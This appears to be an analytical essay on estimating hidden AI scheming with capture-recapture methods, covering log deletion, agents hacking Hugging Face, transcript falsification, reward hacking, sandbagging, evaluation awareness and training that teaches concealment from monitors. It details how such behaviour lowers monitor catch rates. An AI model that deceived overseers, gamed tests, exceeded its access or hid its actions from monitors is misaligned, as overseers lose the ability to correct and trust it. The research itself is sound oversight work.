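In the 277 runs combined, *a* was 0.596 and *b* was 0.604, so the errors nearly cancelled on average. This was partly because the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end. The end state showed 81 per cent of actions from the last fifth of a session but only 44 per cent of those from the first fifth, which later actions had more time to undo. If every outage had hit the first fifth of its sessions, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of the number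 of actions lost.

Theodoro tested the assumption more severely in an earlier study, using live agents with complete logs. A computer then randomly deleted records, more often for actions that could not be detected from the end state.

| Extra loss for actions invisible in the end state | Interval coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 60% | 86% |
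| 80% | 91% |

When the loss was a fifth higher for the invisible actions, the interval contained the true count in only 18.7 per cent of trials. A repeat with different random numbers gave 25.4 per cent. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst would have seen no sign of a problem.

Coverage recovered at higher levels of extra loss only because the intervals became much wider. They averaged 1,903 actions wide at 80 per cent extra loss, compared with 39 with no extra loss. This is probably because this version of the estimator selects among several models of dependence, and strong dependence is easier to detect than weak dependence. The results were most misleading when the difference was large enough to bias the estimate but too small for the procedure to detect.

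### Six conditions

Theodoro drew up six conditions under which an analyst can rely on the estimate. The analyst cannot tell from the estimate whether they hold, so somebody has to check the system's design.

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, its last number is the answer and there is nothing to estimate.
2. Exact identifiers link records of the same action in different logs. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did, interval coverage was 89 per cent in one simulated workplace and 40 per cent in another. With exact identifiers it was about 95 per cent in both.
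3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route the action takes, and no log loses a batch of actions together. When two logs recorded each batch as a single entry, coverage was 76 per cent with one AI model and 20 per cent with another. When the entries were separate but logs lost a whole batch at once, coverage was 47 per cent with the first model.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
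5. The actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks. When the simulation removed 12 consecutive actions at a time, an ordinary interval contained the true count in 56 per cent of trials. A wider interval restored coverage to 95 per cent in the same workplace.

The fifth condition is an identifying assumption that capture histories cannot test. An analyst could allow for some violation of it by reporting a range, as the Brussels study of people who inject drugs did. When Theodoro let the odds ratio between the logs and the end state lie anywhere from 1 to 1.5, the interval contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs. But Theodoro chose these limits after seeing the results, and an agent that deliberately hid its actions could create a much stronger dependence.

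The wider interval in the sixth condition did not correct for sessions in which all the logs were unusually poor at the same time. In one test of such sessions, coverage rose only from 43 to 50 per cent.

### An agent asked to stay uncounted

Theodoro tried once to test the method against an uncooperative agent, using a prompt that explained how the count worked and asked the agent to make the total come out too low. When logs lost whole batches at once, coverage was 61 per cent, compared with 47 per cent under an ordinary prompt, so the request did not make the estimate less reliable. The agent avoided the batch tool altogether in 11 of 23 episodes, which it had done only once under the ordinary prompt. Avoiding the tool would have made its actions easier to count.

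Theodoro acknowledges that this was a weak test. The agent had one episode to succeed and could not examine the counting system, and the prompt did not say where the system was vulnerable. The agent found no new way to escape the count, but a more capable agent with repeated attempts might. The live experiment had no adversary, and its replayed sessions could not react to anything that happened during a run, just as software defects, web pages and citations cannot react.

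An agent that wanted to avoid being counted would have a reason to violate the fifth condition. In an average run of the live experiment, about 56 actions were missing from both logs, and the end state showed 33 of them. If those 56 had been half as visible in the end state as the other actions, 39 would have gone unrecorded, but the formula would have given an estimate of 11. If the end state had shown none of the 56, the formula would have multiplied by zero and given an estimate of zero missing actions.

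An agent might also need to hide only a few actions. Even when the method worked, the typical interval was 32 actions wide, so one or two deliberate omissions would be too few to detect. A count of missing actions doesn't show whether an agent concealed them or a relay dropped them.

Theodoro cites a 2026 study by Jeremy Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also without being asked when doing so raised their reward. Qin and colleagues did not estimate how many entries were missing, and Theodoro's study did not include an agent that removed records for its own benefit.

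## What observed AI behaviour does to the assumptions

Theodoro counted actions, but an investigator looking for schemers could also count sessions, running copies or whole models. With animals, the unit to count is obvious because each vole has one body and one capture history. An AI model can run as thousands of copies at once, each on its own task, and the behaviour of one copy is evidence about the rest.

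Most of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that cheated on tasks, often without trying to hide it from people. Such cheating falls short of scheming, so the evidence is only a rough guide to how schemers would respond to detection.

### What counts as one individual

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the group sent more than 70,000 messages and files. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to one model and most of the rest to another. An analyst could therefore count one incident,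 two models, 700 attackers or many thousands of acts.

Counting models rarely needs statistics, because a company knows which models it runs. The count may also be uninformative. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tested for cheating attempted it some of the time, so the number of cheating models was the number tested.

Experiments by Vaid (2026) in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* show that copies of one model share many dispositions. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which code could pass only by a cheat that the instructions forbade. Some agents could first see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96 per cent of the time after seeing one accepted cheat.

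But copies with identical weights also behaved differently in different circumstances. Of 68 agents working alone who read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. The effect of seeing a cheat accepted lasted mainly within a conversation. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

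This suggests counting sessions, where a session is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Sessions of the same model are still not independent pieces of evidence. For an average such as a catch rate, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 1,000 scheming sessions come equally from four models and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 39 independent sessions, and a confidence interval should be about five times as wide as the usual formula suggests. If ρ is 1, a thousand sessions are worth four.

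Both monitors must also count the same unit. Suppose 1,000 scheming sessions each contain five covert acts, and each of two monitors has a 0.05 chance of flagging any one act. Each monitor flags about 226 sessions at least once. About 51 sessions appear on both lists, which gives the correct estimate of 1,000. If the analyst counts a match only when both monitors flagged the same act, the overlap falls to about 12 and the estimate rises to 4,100. If all the sessions come from one model and the analyst matches them by the model's name, every session on the second list counts as a recapture and the estimate falls to 226.

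### Which way each failure moves the estimate

The table assumes that the analyst counts sessions and uses the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

| Assumption | How AI systems can violate it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population | Sessions end and new ones begin between the two occasions | Too high |
| Reliable marks | Two records of one session fail to match, or a detector flags innocent sessions | Too high |
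| Reliable marks | The analyst mistakes two sessions for one | Too low |
| Independent individuals | Agents copy each other, so detectors catch or miss them in groups | No fixed direction, but the interval is too narrow |
| Independent detectors | Both detectors are best at the same obvious cases | Too low |
| Equal catchability | Some schemers hide better, or leave no evidence that a detector could find | Too low |
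| No response to capture | Only the schemers already caught become harder to catch | Too high |
| No response to capture | Retraining leaves some schemers as easy to catch as before and makes others undetectable | Too low |

### Agents that come and go

The closure assumption fails quickly if monitors watch live agents. Suppose that 1,000 scheming sessions are running when the first monitor looks, each with a catchability of 0.2. Half of them end before the second monitor looks, and 500 others begin. The first monitor catches 200 sessions, of which 100 are still running at the second look. The second monitor also catches 200, including 20 of those 100. The estimate is therefore 2,000, although only 1,500 sessions schemed in total.

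The Hugging Face agents had this kind of turnover. OpenAI launched them in batches over several days, and the runs of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had ended by the morning of 12 July. OpenAI also said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it, according to a statement quoted by readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong.

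A population of deceivers can also grow by recruitment. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. If a population grows this way and nobody leaves, the two-occasion estimate gives its size on the second occasion. Two studies that began on the same day could give very different results if one ran longer.

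It is hard to tell whether an agent was recruited or was already inclined to cheat. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the Hugging Face attack quickly joined it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have converted few agents and mostly gathered those inclined to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

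Marks are easier to keep on AI systems than on rabbits if a company's own computers give each session an identifier. Some of the Hugging Face agents altered what their transcripts showed. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, but found no agent that had successfully changed the stored originals later. False content makes a session harder to recognise as a catch but leaves its identifier in place, so it affects catchability more than marking.

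### Captures that cluster

In Vaid's networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If agents learn a trick from each other, a detector may catch or miss all of them, depending on whether it recognises the trick.

Suppose 1,000 schemers form ten groups of 100, and each group uses its own trick. Each of two detectors independently has a 0.2 chance of recognising each trick. Every schemer has a catchability of 0.2, as in the simplest case, where the two catches of 200 overlap by about 40. But here a detector catches either all of a group or none of it, so the overlap must be a multiple of 100. In about two-thirds of studies the detectors recognise no trick in common, and the formula gives no estimate. If each recognises two tricks and they share one, the estimate is 200 × 200 / 100, or 400.

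The usual confidence interval would treat that overlap as 100 separate recaptures. For judging chance error, it is closer to one.

### A monitor that flags everything employees flag

Companies that use AI agents internally have other AI models, called monitors, review transcripts after the agents have acted, and people then examine what the monitors flag. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged.

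This is a two-list study. Let *E* be the number of transcripts that employees flagged and *M* the number that the monitor flagged. The overlap is also *E*, because the monitor flagged everything on the employees' list. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is therefore

*E* × *M* / *E* = *M*

Read this way, the result implies that the monitor missed nothing, however many transcripts employees flagged. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects that the comparison shows little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

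To illustrate the objection, suppose that 200 of 1,000 scheming sessions are obvious and 800 are subtle. Employees notice a tenth of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, so their list has 20 sessions. The monitor flags all the obvious sessions and 5 per cent of the subtle ones, for a total of 240. Because these include all 20 sessions on the employees' list, the estimated total is 20 × 240 / 20, or 240, even though the monitor has missed 760 sessions.

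The two lists can be biased in this way even if employees never see the monitor's results. Small samples also leave the catch rate for obvious cases uncertain. If a monitor flags all 20 obvious sessions in a sample, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on its catch rate for such sessions is 86 per cent, but if it flags five out of five, the limit is only 55 per cent.

Learning from past catches can increase the dependence. The LessWrong discussion quotes OpenAI as saying that it used its investigation of the Hugging Face incident to make its monitor better at finding the same types of behaviour. That is a sensible safety measure, but it makes the monitor best at finding what people have already found. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a detector that works from users' responses to a model and can find kinds of misbehaviour that developers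 had not thought of. But if a user never notices a deception, there may be no reaction for this detector to find, and no complaint on a list of user reports either.

Companies also test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. These attacks serve the same purpose as the defects Harlan Mills proposed planting in software. A company that knows the catchability from such a test needs only one count of catches to estimate the total. Suppose it monitors 80 per cent of sessions, 70 per cent of synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer, and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those. The overall catchability is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5, so 50 confirmed catches would imply about 100 scheming sessions.

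GovAI recommends that companies publish all three figures. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a person. The calculation also requires synthetic attacks to resemble real ones. If real schemers were half as likely to be caught as synthetic ones, the same 50 catches would imply 200 schemers instead of 100.

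### Rates of misbehaviour and catchability

Most published figures on AI misbehaviour are rates of misbehaviour, meaning the share of all sessions in which a model misbehaves. They don't measure catchability, which is the share of misbehaving sessions that a detector finds. A rate based only on detected cases is the true rate multiplied by catchability. If a monitor finds cheating in 10 per cent of sessions, the model may cheat in 10 per cent of them and always get caught, or cheat in 50 per cent and get caught a fifth of the time.

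UK AISI calls its figures lower bounds for this reason. It checked its monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand. This test is useful, but it may overstate how well the monitor finds cheating that people would miss.

METR's list of 44 incidents is even less suitable for estimating catchability. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and chose 18 incidents for the list because they seemed the most interesting. Another 13 came from what Anthropic had published about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The number of incidents listed for each model depends on what companies disclosed and what METR selected, so it cannot be used to show that one model is harder to catch than another.

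Both sources contain evidence that catchability varies. In five of METR's incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In the British tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and one model rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. A detector that reads reasoning would catch such models less often than one that reads actions. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

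### Schemers that no detector can catch

Some misbehaviour may leave no sign in the record of a single session. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A wrong answer can look the same whether the model was unable to solve the problem or chose not to, so telling the difference requires comparing two runs.

Xu's experiments used a simpler case, in which a system might leak one customer's data to another. In some transcripts, leaks and harmless replies had exactly the same statistical pattern by design. Nine language models acting as monitors did no better than chance on these. Telling the monitors to imagine a second run did not help, but an actual second run with a rule for comparing the two raised accuracy to 90 per cent. Monitors at chance level flag leaks and harmless replies at the same rate, so nobody could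 count a flag as a confirmed capture.

A schemer of this kind has a catchability of zero for every detector that reads one session at a time. Suppose 3,000 such schemers join the running example of 200 easy and 800 hard individuals, bringing the population to 4,000. Each occasion still catches 140, the overlap is still 52, and the estimate is still 377, but the number missed rises from 772 to 3,772.

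The other estimators do not change either, because the new schemers add nothing to any capture frequency. If a company repeated the study every month while the number of undetectable schemers grew from zero to 3,000, the results would vary only by chance.

Xu's experiments show that catchability can be zero for ordinary reasons, without extraordinary skill at deception. They also show that whether behaviour is detectable depends on the detector, since comparing two runs can expose behaviour that isn't visible in any single transcript. They do not show that such schemers exist, and a leak of customer data need not involve a covert aim.

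### Wariness before the first capture

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A schemer that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is trap-shy before anyone has caught it. If some schemers recognise tests better than others, the estimate is too low.

A developer may not learn more about a model by running more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 458 independent test prompts produce no harm, a harm rate of 1 per cent becomes ten times less likely relative to a rate of 0.5 per cent. But if the model settles on a single policy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, all 458 results depend on that policy and may provide little more evidence than one.

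Adding capture occasions does not correct the estimate when some schemers recognise every test. Suppose that half of 1,000 schemers do so and behave well, while the other half each have a 0.2 chance of being caught by each test. Two tests catch 100 each, with 20 caught by both, so the estimate is 500. Twenty tests would catch nearly all of the other half, and the estimate would still be 500.

Pairing a test with a monitor that watches real work could be better. If the monitor has a 0.2 chance of catching each of the 1,000 schemers, it catches 200, including 20 of the 100 that the test caught. The estimate is 100 × 200 / 20, or 1,000. This works only if the schemers that recognise tests are no better than the rest at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor has only a 0.05 chance of catching each of those schemers, it catches 125 in total and the estimate falls to 625.

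The Hugging Face agents showed wariness of this kind outside any experiment on evaluation awareness. They had read a public description of the hacking benchmark and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, although nobody had yet caught them. They showed much less interest in hiding their written reasoning, where they often stated openly what they were doing, so their caution about the scorer still left them easy to catch by reading that reasoning.

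In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. Evaluation awareness could produce that pattern, but so would the cause OpenAI gives, which is that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Missed failures therefore do not show that a model recognised the tests.

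### Training as a response to capture

A company that catches a model misbehaving may retrain it. Retraining changes the weights that all copies share, so it can also affect copies that nobody caught. It may remove the misbehaviour, or only the signs that the detector uses.

The second outcome has occurred in experiments. Vaid describes 2025 work in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to detect cheating from a model's written reasoning, then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention to cheat. Penalising only the final actions can also lead to concealment, according to a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues that Vaid cites.

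*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews experiments in which training against a detector produced honest models in some configurations and evasive ones in others. The result depended on how strong the detector was, how much pressure the training applied and how far it let the model drift from its original behaviour.

Suppose a company has 1,000 scheming sessions a week and two independent detectors, each with a 0.2 chance of catching any session. Each detector catches 200 sessions a week before retraining and 50 after. The table shows three possible explanations.

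| Effect of retraining | Scheming sessions | Caught by each detector | Caught by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters stop scheming | 250 | 50 | 10 | 250 |
| All continue, and all become harder to catch | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| All continue, and three-quarters become undetectable | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 250 |

Capture-recapture can use the overlap to distinguish the first explanation from the second, which is impossible from the number of catches alone, though with an average overlap of 2.5 the estimate would be very imprecise. It cannot distinguish the first explanation from the third, in which training hides some sessions completely and leaves the others as easy to catch as before, because both produce exactly the same data.

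Repeated repairs could have this effect if each one removes only the behaviour that a detector has just found. The commentator Zvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that finding failures in use can help developers identify the underlying problem, but patching each failure separately leaves that problem in place. In terms of the table, patching would remove the visible sessions first and leave a population that is harder to count.

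A capture that other agents can see may create more offenders. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated too. Agents copied a cheat less often when it was labelled as rejected than when it was labelled as accepted, but they could still see a method that passed the faulty test. An explicit warning from an honest agent reduced copying more. The record of a rejected cheat therefore seems to have led other agents to offend, an effect that model Mb leaves out because it assumes a capture changes only the catchability of the individual caught.

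Catchability may also change over time for reasons other than capture. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws partly on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable. Even if catchability fell equally for all schemers, the estimate would become much less precise. With 1,000 schemers, halving catchability from 0.2 to 0.1 in both samples would cut the expected number caught twice from 40 to 10.

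### Arguments that the method could still work

Capture-recapture may suit AI systems better than animals, because copies of a model are identical, unlike individual animals. If the copies are equally easy to catch, the main source of bias disappears. An analyst could also remove the effect of differences between models by estimating each model separately and adding up the results. In Vaid's results, Claude Opus 5.5 acted the same way in all 84 cases, which shows how uniform copies can be.

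However, identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. One added sentence changed the rate at which agents cheated from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, and real tasks differ by far more than a sentence. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another group that responded differently to the same prohibition. Uniformity could also be a disadvantage. If all 1,000 scheming copies had a catchability of 0.001, two detectors would catch about one copy each and almost never the same one, so the method would almost never give an estimate.

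A more optimistic argument is that most schemers are clumsy. None of the agents in METR's list effectively disabled a monitor or erased its own traces. The Hugging Face agents stated their discoveries in their reasoning, their falsified transcripts were easy to notice, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If only a fifth of schemers are hard to catch, the estimate can be fairly good. With the catchabilities from the running example, a population of 800 easy-to-catch and 200 hard-to-catch individuals gave an estimate of 838, against a true total of 1,000.

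But the caught agents would look mostly clumsy in either case. In the running example, only a fifth of the population is easy to catch, yet the two occasions catch 150 easy individuals and 78 hard ones. An investigator who judged by the catches would conclude that two-thirds of the population was easy to catch. Adding the 3,000 undetectable schemers would not change that conclusion. Evidence that most agents are clumsy is good evidence about the agents people have found. Today's agents may well be mostly clumsy, but this evidence cannot establish how many skilled ones there are.

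Detectors that read a model's internal activations might supply an independent list where text monitors cannot, because a schemer may control what it writes without controlling the computation behind it. In the population of 4,000, text monitors cannot catch 3,000 at all. If an internal detector had a 0.1 chance of catching any schemer, it would catch about 400, including about 14 of the 140 that a text monitor caught. The estimate would then be about 140 × 400 / 14, or 4,000. This requires the internal detector to be equally likely to catch every schemer.

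That calculation is the best case for the idea, and there is little evidence that detectors meet its condition. Vaid trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activations, to recognise when the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had been told it could cheat. On a scale where agents working alone score 0 and agents told they could cheat score 1, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlapped. The probe measured something like permission to cheat, and Vaid did not test whether it caught cheats that a text monitor would miss.

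Training can also weaken internal detectors. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites two studies from 2025 in which models learned to evade such detectors while keeping the behaviour, and also evaded probes that the training had not used. If the internal detector had only a 0.02 chance of catching each of the 3,000, it would catch 160 schemers in all, and the estimate would fall from 4,000 to 1,600.

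The most practical defence of the method is that it can be applied to stored logs. A finished session cannot become trap-shy, because a later review cannot change what the agent did. The sessions from a given week form a closed population, their identifiers serve as marks, and several reviewers can examine them separately, as inspectors do with a document. Using logs therefore removes the response to capture within the study and most of the problems of closure and marking, provided that the logs are complete. Theodoro's experiments showed that this condition is hard to meet.

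Reviewing logs does not remove wariness that an agent had before the session began. The Hugging Face agents tried to alter their transcripts because they expected someone to read them. A reviewer reading a single transcript also cannot find evidence that lies outside it. And once a company uses the results to train its next model, capture again affects behaviour, this time from one study to the next.

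The reviewers may also share blind spots, because there is too much text to review without AI help. Wijk and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The LessWrong discussion quotes their account of one transcript, in which an agent had submitted malicious code with a misleading description. The first AI reviewer did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that either reviewer had understated it on purpose. Whatever the reason, two lenient reviewers would miss many of the same cases, and their agreement would lower the estimate of how many were missed.
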